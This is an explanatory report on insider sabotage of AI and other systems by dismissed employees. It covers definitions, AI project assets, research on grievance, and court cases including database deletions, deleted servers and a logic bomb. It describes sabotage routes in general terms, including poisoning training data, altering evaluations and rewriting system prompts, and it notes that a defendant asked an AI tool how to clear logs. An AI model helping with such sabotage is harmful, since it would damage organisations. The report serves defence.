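# Dismissed engineers, resentment and insider sabotage of AI projects

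## What is insider sabotage, and what in an AI project can be damaged?

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, data or products by someone who has or once had authorised access to them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually fear sabotage by a dismissed engineer who had access to almost everything and believes she was treated unfairly. Her login may still work because nobody has disabled it, she may remember a password her team shares, or she may have added code weeks earlier that will delete files after she leaves. Most people who lose a job do nothing like this, but the rare person who does can destroy months of work in an evening.

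The vocabulary used to describe insider sabotage comes from government security agencies and from researchers who study insider crime in other industries. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2021) is based on more than 3,000 incidents, nearly all of them outside AI. It lists 28% of victims under finance and insurance, 20% under public administration and 6.5% under information technology, with no separate category for AI companies.

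### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples in *Defining Insider Threats* include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians, repair staff and the people who develop the organisation's products.

Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used a narrower definition, under which people were insiders only if they exploited, or intended to exploit, their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Calling someone an insider was therefore an accusation. NPSA dropped that condition partly because a literature review found that most definitions rested on access alone. The old wording also did not distinguish the whole workforce from the few people in it who pose a threat. Under the newer definition,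 everyone with a staff badge is an insider, regardless of conduct.

Both agencies include people who have left, and both include knowledge as well as access. Knowledge matters after a dismissal because an engineer whose accounts are all closed still knows which server holds the only backup and which colleague approves requests without reading them. In this report, "insider" refers only to people. Some recent work also uses the word for AI systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to both.

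### Sabotage and the acts that resemble it

CISA describes sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Its examples include contaminating a clean room, deleting code and ignoring maintenance procedures on purpose. INSA, a US intelligence and national security alliance, emphasises the aim, describing an insider who destroys property specifically to harm the organisation or someone in it.

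The word "destroys" is too narrow for computer systems, because saboteurs also alter data. When Gardner and colleagues counted methods of sabotage, modifying critical data was the most common, with 135 incidents, compared with 91 for deleting it, 79 for making a service unavailable and 42 for inserting malicious code. Their collection includes only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so it leaves out incidents that an employer settled privately or never noticed, and it probably undercounts alterations that are hard to notice.

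A hypothetical chatbot engineer, Mara, illustrates how sabotage differs from theft and espionage. If she deletes the saved copies of the model so that her employer misses its launch date, she commits sabotage. If she copies the training code to a private drive to use in her next job, she commits theft, though the company still has its code. If she secretly passes the same code to a foreign government, she commits espionage.

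Leaking is disclosure without permission. For example, Mara sends a journalist the test scores of an unreleased model because she enjoys being the source. US defence training material, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, limits the word to deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media, but people in companies use it for any confidential material. Whistleblowing can involve the same documents, but its purpose is to expose wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, as when Mara tells a regulator that the company hid a failed safety test. The law protects only some disclosures of this kind.

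An insider can also cause damage by honest error. Mara means to clear out old files, types the wrong folder name and deletes the saved copies of the model. The company's loss is the same as in the first example, and the system's logs may contain the same command under the same name. Only her intention differs, and investigators have to infer it from other evidence, such as whether she reported the loss or tried to hide it. CISA divides unintentional harm into negligence, where a person knows the rule and ignores it, and accidents.

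The same conduct can fall under several of these headings. A person who copies the code and then deletes the company's version has committed both theft and sabotage. Motive can also affect which heading applies. Falsifying test scores is fraud when an engineer raises them to earn a bonus, but sabotage when the engineer lowers them to make a rival's project fail.

A grievance is a person's belief that their employer has wronged them, whether or not it has. People also commit sabotage for money or for a cause, but grievance is a common motive. CISA writes that many insiders want to "get even" over promotions, bonuses, desirable travel or the loss of their job. Some of these look trivial to outsiders, but the risk depends on how they look to the person with access.

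### How the job ends

In a dismissal, an employer ends a person's job, either by firing them for conduct or performance or by laying them off to cut posts. Suspension and resignation are not dismissals, but they belong in the same discussion because all four leave a person with some warning and some period of continued access.

A firing for poor performance rarely comes as a surprise. The employer has usually given warnings or set a performance improvement plan, which is a list of targets with a deadline, and the person may spend weeks expecting to be fired while still having access to every account. That is enough time to plant a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when a set condition is met, such as a date arriving or its author's account being disabled. Gardner and colleagues describe a programmer at a financial institution who planted one shortly after his employer put him on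 a performance improvement plan. A firing for serious misconduct can be much more abrupt, because the employer chooses the moment and can close the accounts during the dismissal meeting.

Warning of a layoff often reaches all staff at once, including people who will keep their jobs. Rumours start early, and the law may add a delay. Employers in the United States must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff above a certain size, and those in the European Union must consult staff representatives. People under notice don't necessarily keep their access, however. An employer can close their accounts and pay them through the notice period, or have them work normally until the last afternoon.

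Suspension is awkward because the employee still has a job but knows that an investigation is under way and may well guess how it will end. Since the employer might bring them back, it tends to pause their accounts rather than delete them, and a hurried pause can miss some. An employee who resigns knows the date before anyone else and can prepare while nobody is watching. Most then work out their notice with normal access. Some resignations are effectively dismissals, because the employer has made the job unbearable in the hope that the person will leave.

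The incident counts are some evidence that departures matter. Among the stresses that Gardner and colleagues recorded in offenders' lives, the most common was termination of employment, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation, with 245. An internal change of position, which would include a demotion, was third, with 55. These counts cover theft and fraud as well as sabotage, and they include only people who offended, so an employer cannot use them to estimate how likely a given leaver is to do harm.

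Security agencies now treat departures as a separate topic. CISA's *ISC Guide on Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations*, which a US interagency committee wrote mainly to address workplace violence, gives advice for before, during and after the departure. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA also added material on departures when it revised its general insider threat guide on 9 September 2026.

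### The parts of an AI project

To build a model like those behind chatbots, staff gather a very large amount of text and other data. They write code that feeds the data to the model on a computing cluster, and over weeks or months the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They test the result, write instructions for it and release it to users. Each step produces something that a person with access could delete or change.

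Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to ask, for each critical asset, who has authorised access, what kind of access it is, how to revoke it, and what it would cost to lose or replace the asset. Their advice is for organisations in general, and AI companies publish little about who has access to what, so the answers below are based on common engineering practice and may not hold at every company.

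Training data varies in how hard it is to replace. Staff can download web text again, although some pages will have vanished, and they can rerun the filtering code to recreate a filtered collection. To replace answers and ratings that it paid people to write, the company would have to hire people again. A data team usually has permission to change the collection, while many researchers can read it. Staff soon notice deleted data because training jobs fail. Data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, is harder to catch because the collection is too large for anyone to read in full. A clean backup helps only if someone realises that the current copy is bad.

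Nearly every engineer can access all or much of the code, which is also the easiest part of a project to restore. Engineers keep code in a version-control system, which records who changed what and can bring back any earlier version, and many have a full copy on their own machines. Deleting the code in anger therefore does little damage. A small wrong change is more dangerous, because a slightly mistaken formula can make a model learn badly for weeks without producing an error message. Companies commonly require a colleague to review each change to shared code, but researchers also run experiments with code that only they have seen.

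The computing cluster consists of specialised chips, numbering in the thousands in the largest projects, connected by a fast network and managed by software that assigns jobs to machines. Researchers can start and stop their own jobs. A smaller infrastructure team has privileged access, which means it can change or delete systems and data that ordinary users cannot, and can stop everyone's jobs. Damage done through software seldom ruins the chips, and the team can reinstall lost software, but the computing time lost while the cluster is idle cannot be recovered and is expensive on a large cluster.

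During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that point. If a machine fails, training resumes from the latest one. Checkpoints are so large that staff routinely delete old ones, so several people on the project may have permission to delete them, and a deletion does not look odd in itself. If the latest checkpoint is lost, training has to resume from the one before, and if all of them are lost, so is the whole run to date. The company can then train again from the start if it has the data, the code and the same amount of computing, but the new model will be similar, not identical.

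The final weights are the finished product, and a company has reason to protect them from both theft and sabotage. Limiting who can read the weights protects against theft, but protecting against sabotage requires a separate limit on who can delete or overwrite them. The weights are most exposed just after training, when there may be only one or two copies, in storage that the training team can still write to. If those copies are destroyed and no late checkpoint survives, the only remedy is to repeat the training. Once the model is in use, a saboteur would struggle to erase the weights because copies sit on many machines, and people outside the company also hold copies if the developer has published them.

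Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. They consist of questions or tasks, code that scores the answers, and the recorded results. Many researchers can usually edit at least some of this. Staff can rerun a test cheaply if the model and the questions are intact, but questions written by outside experts take time and money to replace. Managers who rely on an altered result may release a model that failed or hold back one that passed.

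A deployed model also works from written instructions, often called a system prompt, which the company's software places before each user's message. They set the model's tone, its limits and the subjects it should avoid. Product engineers normally maintain them, and some companies require a second person to approve changes. If a saboteur rewrites the prompt, the model follows the altered version with every user until someone restores the original. The text is short, and anyone with a saved copy can restore it in minutes.

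People reach all of these parts through accounts. An engineer has a personal account, and perhaps a privileged one as well. A service account is used by a program instead of a person, for instance to write checkpoints to storage every few hours. The program logs in with a key or token, a long string of characters that works like a password, and the engineer who set it up may have kept a copy. Revocation, the cancelling of an account, key or token, is simple for a personal account because it is in the leaver's name. It is harder for a service account, which has no person's name on it and which the training run may need, and the account can go on working for years after its creator has left. How much of the project the company could rebuild also depends on what each account can delete, since a backup is of little use if the same login can delete both it and the original.

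## Why does losing a job lead a few people to sabotage and most people not?

Security researchers and organisational psychologists have both tried to explain why a few people who lose a job turn to sabotage. The security researchers studied the case files of people who sabotaged their employers' computers. The psychologists measured how workers respond to unfair treatment, usually by counting thefts or lawsuits. Neither group studied AI companies.

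### The 49 saboteurs

Many of the often-quoted figures about insider saboteurs come from a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The project's *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents that took place in the United States between 1996 and 2002, drawn from news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. Every victim belonged to a "critical infrastructure" sector, a government category that includes banking, energy and food, and 63% were in information and telecommunications. The study covered only insiders whose main aim was to harm the organisation or a particular person, and left out those who mainly wanted money or information.

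For each incident, the team traced events from the damage back to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigative reports and court records, interviewed people who had handled the cases, and answered several hundred questions about each incident. If a file lacked the answer to a question, they left that case out of the percentage for that question, so the percentages are based on slightly different numbers of cases.

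At the time of the attack, 59% of the 49 insiders were former employees or contractors and 41% still worked for the organisation. Of those who had left, 48% had been fired, 7% had been laid off and 38% had resigned. This means about 16 of the 49 insiders, roughly a third, had been fired or laid off, and about 11 had resigned.

A specific event or series of events triggered the insider's actions in 92% of the cases. This figure covers triggers of any kind, though later writers often describe it as the share who attacked after a bad event at work. The work events Keeney and colleagues list are termination of employment (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). They do not say whether "termination" includes resignations and expired contracts, which might explain why 47% is higher than the one-third of insiders whom employers had dismissed.

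Before the incident, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, and in 92% of those cases it was about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents, but 57% of the insiders had more than one motive, and 41% wanted to settle a particular complaint. A graphic artist learned that his company planned to suspend him and, hours later, deleted material from its website. He told police he had done it out of anger.

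Even angry insiders usually planned ahead. Keeney and colleagues found that 62% of the insiders had made plans, and 27% had taken technical steps in advance, such as testing a logic bomb or sabotaging backups. In 31% of cases someone else, most often a colleague, knew something of what the insider intended or was doing. Before the sabotage, 80% had behaved in a way that worried somebody, but the examples include lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work, which are common in most offices.

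The figures on motive are less reliable than those on job status because the researchers interviewed only one of the saboteurs, along with representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies. Most of what they recorded about motive therefore came from court papers or from people on the other side of the dispute. An investigator who already thinks a fired administrator acted out of spite is likely to record that as the motive.

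### What the percentages leave out

Like the counts by Gardner and colleagues, these percentages cover only people who offended. The share of saboteurs who had a grievance can be very different from the share of aggrieved people who turn to sabotage, as some invented numbers show.

A grievance could make sabotage much more likely and still leave it very rare. Suppose that 100,000 people have privileged access to their employers' systems, 20,000 of them have a grievance, and 20 of the 100,000 commit sabotage in a year. If 85% of the saboteurs have a grievance, then 17 of the 20,000 aggrieved people commit sabotage, or fewer than one in a thousand, compared with 3 of the other 80,000. The aggrieved people would be about 23 times as likely to commit sabotage as the others.

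But suppose instead that grievances are common and 80,000 people have one. The rate of sabotage is then 17 in 80,000 among the aggrieved and 3 in 20,000 among the rest, so a grievance makes little difference. The 85% figure fits both cases. Choosing between them requires knowing how many similar employees had a grievance and did not commit sabotage, which Keeney and colleagues did not set out to measure.

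The rate of sabotage among dismissed workers must be low. Employers in the United States lay off or fire well over a million people in an ordinary month, or more than 80 million over seven years. Keeney and colleagues found about 16 dismissed saboteurs in a period of that length. They did not claim to have found every case, and they note that organisations often keep such incidents from the police. Even if they had missed a thousand cases for each one they found, fewer than one dismissal in 5,000 would have led to sabotage. The rate among system administrators must be higher, because most dismissed people never had such powerful access, but nobody can calculate it from these files.

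### From disappointment to attack

Two of the same researchers later returned to the files with a colleague to work out how the cases had developed over time. In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) could use only 30 of the 49 cases because the other files held too little information. They built a system dynamics model, a diagram of factors that raise or lower one another, sometimes in feedback loops. To teach people the model, they invented a company called iAssemble and an employee called Ian.

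Ian joins the company at its start and runs its computers alone for four years. Nobody questions what he does with them, and he comes to expect that nobody will. In the model, each expectation an employer meets encourages a bigger one, and expectations grow fastest where managers are lax. The real insiders had expected such things as control over the network, permission to keep personal files on it, or a bonus of a certain size.

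Then the company grows and makes somebody else lead administrator. Moore and colleagues call this a precipitating event, meaning anything that takes away a freedom or recognition the insider has got used to. A dismissal can be one, and so can a new supervisor who starts to enforce an old rule. The effect depends on how much the event differs from what the person expected, so of two people who lose the same job, only one may feel wronged.

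Disgruntlement usually shows first in behaviour, when the employee starts to cause trouble at work. An employer who notices often responds with a sanction, such as a reprimand, a demotion or a cut in access. This works with some people, but others take it as further proof that the company is against them, so they behave worse and receive a heavier sanction. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the person's character, and they suggest trying help, such as counselling, as well as punishment. They admit their case files contain little evidence on whether any countermeasure works.

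Meanwhile, the insider may be collecting what Moore and colleagues call unknown access paths, which are ways into the system that the employer doesn't know about. An insider can create one by setting up a secret account or stealing a password, and an employer can create one by losing track of who has access. For example, a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy month and later resigns, leaving nobody at the company who knows the developer has it. Hidden access makes further preparation harder to detect, and a cautious person who has gone undetected may grow bolder. Ian and a colleague shared passwords months before iAssemble fires him. On the day he is fired, he uses the colleague's account to plant a logic bomb, which deletes the programs the business runs on a week later.

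An employer's habits can make sabotage easier. Managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less and so discover fewer warning signs, which then seems to justify the trust. Moore and colleagues call this the trust trap. They do not recommend distrust, because heavy monitoring lowers morale and can cause resentment.

The model is based on 30 insiders. All of them had unmet expectations, 97% had been through at least one stressful event, 97% had attracted attention for worrying conduct, and 75% had created access paths unknown to the employer. But almost anyone with a job has an unmet expectation. All 30 also had what Moore and colleagues call a personal predisposition, and the signs they accepted ranged from addiction and arrests to bullying, misuse of expenses and poor hygiene. Someone who searches a known offender's file for any item on such a list will usually find one. The researchers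 also drew their observations from these cases and then checked them against data from the same study, so this was not an independent test of the model. They say that comparisons of this kind do not support confident claims about other cases.

The "critical path" is a simpler account that also covers spying, leaking and workplace violence. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes four elements that tend to appear in order. A person joins the organisation with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules. Stress at home, at work or over money then aggravates those weaknesses. The person begins to behave in ways that worry others, and finally the organisation makes matters worse by ignoring the signs or responding too harshly. The risk rises as these elements accumulate. Very few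 employees have all four, and sensible intervention can stop even those few from doing harm.

In both accounts, the employer affects the outcome, but Shaw and Sellers put more weight on character. They write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This claim is hard to test, because anyone who commits such an act will look badly adjusted afterwards. Their evidence on bad handling by employers includes the case of a chief information officer who attacked his former company several years after it dismissed him. He blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him.

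Some of their statistics need care. They write that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems, but their notes don't make clear which study this comes from. The figure is far above the one-third share in Keeney and colleagues' sample. They also attribute percentages on visible planning to a study of the financial sector, but these match Keeney and colleagues' figures exactly.

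The path is still widely used. In a more recent version for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Shaw adds the "crime scripts" that insiders follow to carry out the act. The preface to *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Department of Defense, calls the path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model. Investigators can use it to organise what they learn about an offender, but they cannot learn from it how many other people went through the same four stages and stayed harmless.

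### Testing whether unfairness causes harm

Case files cannot show whether unfair treatment causes people to harm an employer, because they include no fairly treated people for comparison. In a better test, researchers would impose the same loss on two groups, treat one of them worse, and see whether that group does more damage.

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) examined a related grievance, a temporary 15% pay cut at manufacturing plants. The cut lasted ten weeks and affected two plants, while a third kept its normal pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Retaliation Seen as Impetus for Theft Among Workers*. At one plant, the researchers explained fully and sympathetically why the company needed the cut, and theft rose from 3% to 4% of inventory. At the other, they gave only a limited explanation, and theft rose from 3% to 8%. Theft did not increase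 at the third plant. After the company restored full pay, theft returned to normal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Ties Unexplained Pay Cuts to Thefts*.

Workers in both plants lost the same share of their pay, so the money alone does not explain why theft rose so much more in one of them. The obvious candidate is how the company explained the cut, but with only one plant in each condition, some other difference, such as a disliked foreman, could account for part of the gap. Unlike dismissed engineers, these workers had also kept their jobs. And theft gives an underpaid worker something back, whereas deleting a company's files gives the person only the satisfaction of having hurt it.

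Greenberg (1993) studied the question in a laboratory in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*. Students did a task for pay. According to 1cademy's summary, *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, those who heard a curt, uninformative explanation of the pay rate took extra money more often than those who heard a full one. This gives some support to the plant study, since the laboratory removes differences between factories. But a student taking a little extra money is very different from an administrator destroying a database.

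Other studies of theft are mixed. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem about how much stealing they had observed. Their views of how fairly the restaurant made decisions and how wrong stealing is helped to explain their answers, but job satisfaction and the fairness of their pay did not. Sieh (1987), in *Garment Workers*, interviewed 16 retired garment workers and found no link between feeling unfairly treated and stealing or other misconduct. Sixteen retrospective interviews are weaker evidence than a field experiment, but they are a reminder that many aggrieved workers do not steal or otherwise misbehave.

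Most research on dismissal has used lawsuits as the outcome. *The winding road from employee to complainant* (Lind, Greenberg and colleagues, 2000) reports structured interviews with 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. The study looked at what led people to consider claiming wrongful termination and what led them to file. Claims were most closely related to how people felt the employer had treated them at the time of the dismissal, and to how much money they expected to win. Joel Brockner's *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair* (2006) reports that 1% of those who thought the process highly fair had filed a claim, compared with 17% of those who thought it least fair.

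Unlike the sabotage studies, this one includes people who did nothing, so it can compare them with those who acted. It still relies on people's memories, and someone who has already hired a lawyer may remember the dismissal as harsher than it was. A lawsuit is also a lawful way to pursue a complaint, and it may replace revenge as easily as accompany it.

*Sabotage in the Workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) analysed a published collection of workers' own stories about sabotage and found that injustice was the most common cause. Workers who described disrespectful personal treatment were more likely to have retaliated, while those who described an unfair outcome, such as low pay, were more likely to have tried to even things up for themselves. The sabotage was more severe when several kinds of injustice were combined. Like Keeney and colleagues' work, though, the study included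 only people who had committed sabotage, so it can't compare them with workers who had not. People explaining their own misconduct also have a reason to blame the boss.

The sabotage studies had no comparison group, and the studies that did compare people looked at theft and lawsuits instead. Together, they make it likely that bad treatment turns some people against an employer, and that how an employer handles a decision matters as well as what it decides. They give no estimate of how much a humiliating dismissal raises the chance of sabotage. An industry paper, *Perceived Lack of Control (Injustice)*, suggests that the link exists because people who feel they have no control over events feel injustice more keenly, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

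### Personality, money and opportunity

The person may matter more than the dismissal. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine specialists, eight of them clinical psychologists. They concluded that solid evidence links individual predispositions to insider attacks. The recurring traits are narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), low agreeableness and a quick temper. But they also report that few studies include any psychological data on insiders, and that many of those assessed people only after the event or described single cases. For that and other reasons, they advised against testing every applicant.

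Keeney and colleagues' data on character are ambiguous. They found that 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, which Shaw and Sellers cite as evidence of earlier rule-breaking. But 96% of the group were men, arrests are common among American men, and the study gives no arrest rate for similar men who did not commit sabotage. A later experiment by Greenberg on petty theft, described in CU Times' *Turning to Ethics to Prevent Employee Theft* (2002), gives slightly better evidence that character matters. Researchers invited 270 customer service employees to take two dollars in pennies from a bowl as payment for staying late. Those who had shown a less developed sense of morality in an earlier survey were more likely to take up to ten cents too much. Employees who had been through the company's ethics programme took less, as did those who believed the money was their manager's.

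Personality is also part of the grievance explanation. In Moore and colleagues' model, it affects how fast a person's expectations grow and how they take a reprimand. It might explain why one of ten people laid off together does something destructive, but it can't explain why he does it that week, after years in the same job with the same personality.

The role of money is harder to judge because Keeney and colleagues excluded people who were mainly after it. Their finding that revenge was the leading motive partly reflects that choice. Low pay does appear to be linked to theft. Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* reports research by Chen and Sandino that found less theft in retail stores with higher wages. They suggest that better-paid staff are happier and have more to lose, and that such stores attract more honest applicants. These findings don't easily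 carry over to sabotage, which rarely makes money for the person who does it. Financial worries probably matter more as a source of strain, and Moore and colleagues list disputes over bonuses and missing severance pay among the stresses in their cases.

Opportunity is the explanation with the clearest evidence. Of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied, 86% had technical jobs, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Only 43% still had permission to use the system when they attacked. In 26% of the cases, the employer had never closed a former worker's access, and in another 31% the employer had closed it but the insider got in anyway. Sixty per cent of the attacks used a compromised account, often a colleague's, and 61% involved only simple methods such as ordinary user commands. Among the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65% of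 the employers had not changed them after the person left.

This pattern partly reflects the choice of cases, because incidents of computer sabotage mostly involve people who could use the computers. Most organisations that leave old passwords in place may well suffer no harm, but these cases cannot show how many do. Opportunity still differs from the other explanations, because sabotage requires some means of access but does not require a grievance, a personality disorder or a debt. Access does not explain why someone chooses to use it for sabotage, however, since thousands of administrators could ruin their employers and do not.

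### What most people do instead

The garment workers Sieh studied had complaints about every part of their jobs, and they either put up with the problems or went to the boss. Most of the dismissed workers in Lind and colleagues' study did not make a legal claim. By Brockner's figures, this was true of 83% of those who felt most unfairly treated. If so few aggrieved people take a lawful step that might bring them money, it is less surprising that hardly any commit sabotage, which is a crime and will not bring them money.

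Fear of prison or a bad reference may hold some people back. Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of the saboteurs they studied had not considered how severe the consequences might be, although prosecutors later charged 90% of them. Other people may have accepted the employer's reasons, found another job quickly, or never had the access to do much damage. Shaw and Sellers count such things as mitigating factors but say little about which matter most. To find out, researchers would have to interview administrators who left angry and could still get in, but left the systems alone.

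## What have dismissed engineers done to their former employers' systems?

The employers in this section include a US government contractor, a manufacturer and a Chinese estate agency. None was an AI developer, but their cases are useful because they share a pattern in which a worker with a grievance still had a way into the employer's systems and used it. The evidence comes from court documents, statements by prosecutors and police, and press reports of trials.

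### Accounts left open

On 18 February 2025, Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to offences that included conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation. Muneeb received three years and three months in prison and Sohaib two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's May 2026 press release, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

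Opexus had missed those convictions when it hired the twins. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company admits mistakes in both the hiring and the firing. The convictions surfaced when Sohaib was due to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC required a background check because the job would have given him free access to sensitive bank data. FDIC officials then warned Opexus's chief information security officer that both brothers were insider threats, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). So the company seems to have had a specific warning about the two men before it called them to the meeting.

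The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what followed. A grand jury approved its accusations for trial, but a court may later find some of them unproven. According to the indictment, Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., as it fired him, and had also cut off his remote connection. He tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb got in at about the same time and told his brother that he was still connected.

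At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government agency's database, locked other users out and deleted it. At 4:58 he deleted a database that the Department of Homeland Security was using for live work. By 5:52, prosecutors say, he had deleted about 96 databases. Many held requests for government records that people had made under the Freedom of Information Act, and others held sensitive investigation files.

At 4:59, and again at 5:44, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. Prosecutors also say the brothers used an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed. Muneeb apparently needed little expertise to cause this damage, because he already had access and could look up what he didn't know. Most of the attacks in the 2005 case study were also technically simple, long before such tools existed.

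At 5:14 Sohaib said the authorities would probably raid the place. Prosecutors could quote the conversation because the twins had forgotten to end a Microsoft Teams recording, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026).

Closing Muneeb's account at 4:50 would have prevented the deletions, but perhaps not everything that came later, because the brothers still had their company laptops. According to the indictment, Muneeb copied 1,805 files from his laptop to a USB drive between 6:22 and 6:28. The files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by the Department of Homeland Security, and the day after that someone wiped both brothers' company laptops.

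Other accounts differ on the timing. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025), a post on the website DataBreaches.net, cites a report by the security firm Mandiant, seen by Bloomberg News, that Muneeb deleted 33 databases while still in his meeting with human resources. This could fit the indictment if the meeting went on for a while after the brothers learned they had lost their jobs. The Justice Department's press release is harder to reconcile with the indictment, because it spreads the 96 deletions over "several hours" and the indictment puts them all within 56 minutes. The indictment is more precise and gives a time for each step.

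Certain agencies permanently lost all the information requests they had received between 14 and 18 February, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That gap would fit a restoration from a four-day-old backup, though the report does not give the cause. Another agency lost its request records from 18 February to 18 March, so the disruption there seems to have continued long after the deletions stopped.

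### What the courts have established

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page for possible victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He had faced ten counts. Besides the conspiracy charge, the indictment contains only two computer fraud counts against him, one for damaging the computer that held a Homeland Security database and one for taking EEOC information, so the plea presumably covers both. The wire fraud counts concern a separate scheme in which he used stolen passwords to get into strangers' airline and other online accounts. The plea leaves other charges unproven, including the theft of tax information on at least 450 people.

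Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his guilty plea. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he sent handwritten letters from prison calling his lawyer ineffective and asking to represent himself. The Justice Department's page still listed the guilty plea in July 2026. When reporters first questioned him in 2025, he said he did not recall any of it and that anything he had done was for work, according to Claims Journal.

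Sohaib came close to pleading guilty at the same hearing. He had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered no. He then dismissed his lawyer and represented himself. The judge allowed prosecutors to show the jury Sohaib's signed statement with the references to a plea removed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

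On 7 May 2026 the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The press release describes both brothers deleting databases, but the indictment attributes every deletion to Muneeb, because Sohaib had already lost access. Sohaib's conspiracy conviction was for joining the plan.

He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 9 September 2026. However, the Justice Department's page on the case, last updated on 10 July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December and does not say which brother it is for. The page and the press release both predate the September hearing, so they do not show whether it took place, and neither gives a sentence for either man.

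Resentment over the dismissal may explain why the databases disappeared on the afternoon of the firing, and the head of the department's Criminal Division described the crime as retaliation. But the brothers had begun to misuse their access before they were fired. On 1 February, more than two weeks earlier, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had complained to the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database, and somebody used it to read that person's email.

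### Four months after the last day

Kandula Nagaraju, who had worked for the Singapore IT services company NCS, waited much longer. He was on a team of about 20 people who managed a system NCS used to test new software before release. The company ended his contract in October 2022 for poor performance, and his last day was 16 November. He was upset because he thought he had done good work, according to court documents that the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in June 2024.

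Nagaraju returned to India without a job, and in January 2023 he used an administrator login to enter the test system six times. He came back to Singapore in February for a new job and entered the system again. In March he entered it 13 more times. He deleted all of its roughly 180 virtual servers, simulated computers that run on shared physical machines, over the weekend of 18 and 19 March. On the next working day, the team found that it could not reach the system.

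NCS put its loss at about S$918,000 (US$680,000), even though the servers held no sensitive information. It blamed a human oversight for the failure to close Nagaraju's access. A court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison.

Muneeb Akhter acted within minutes of his dismissal, when an employer might expect him to be angriest. Nagaraju deleted the servers four months after leaving NCS, when he already had another job. An employer therefore cannot assume that the danger from an open account will fade with time or once the former employee finds other work. Nagaraju's 20 visits to the system also gave NCS repeated chances to notice a login that nobody should have been using.

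### Code planted before the dismissal

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for Eaton, a maker of power equipment, from 2007 to 2019. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. He then began to sabotage those systems, according to the US Justice Department's releases on his conviction and sentence in 2025. By August 2019 his code was crashing servers and preventing people from logging in, and he had deleted some colleagues' user profiles.

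Lu also prepared for his own departure by writing a logic bomb that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account in its staff directory. Its name abbreviated the question of whether Davis Lu was still enabled in that directory. The company disabled his account on 9 September 2019, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world. The department's two releases differ on whether the company terminated him that day or put him on leave and asked for his laptop, so the final dismissal may have come slightly later.

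Eaton closed Lu's account promptly, which Opexus and NCS had failed to do in their cases, but closing it triggered the damage. Lu had lost some of his access a year earlier, when his duties shrank, yet he kept enough to plant the code. An employer that thinks only about the day of the dismissal would miss both the earlier grievance and the months in which he acted on it.

Prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Lu's lawyers put it at less than $5,000. In March 2025 a jury convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers. That August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release.

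### Somebody else's login

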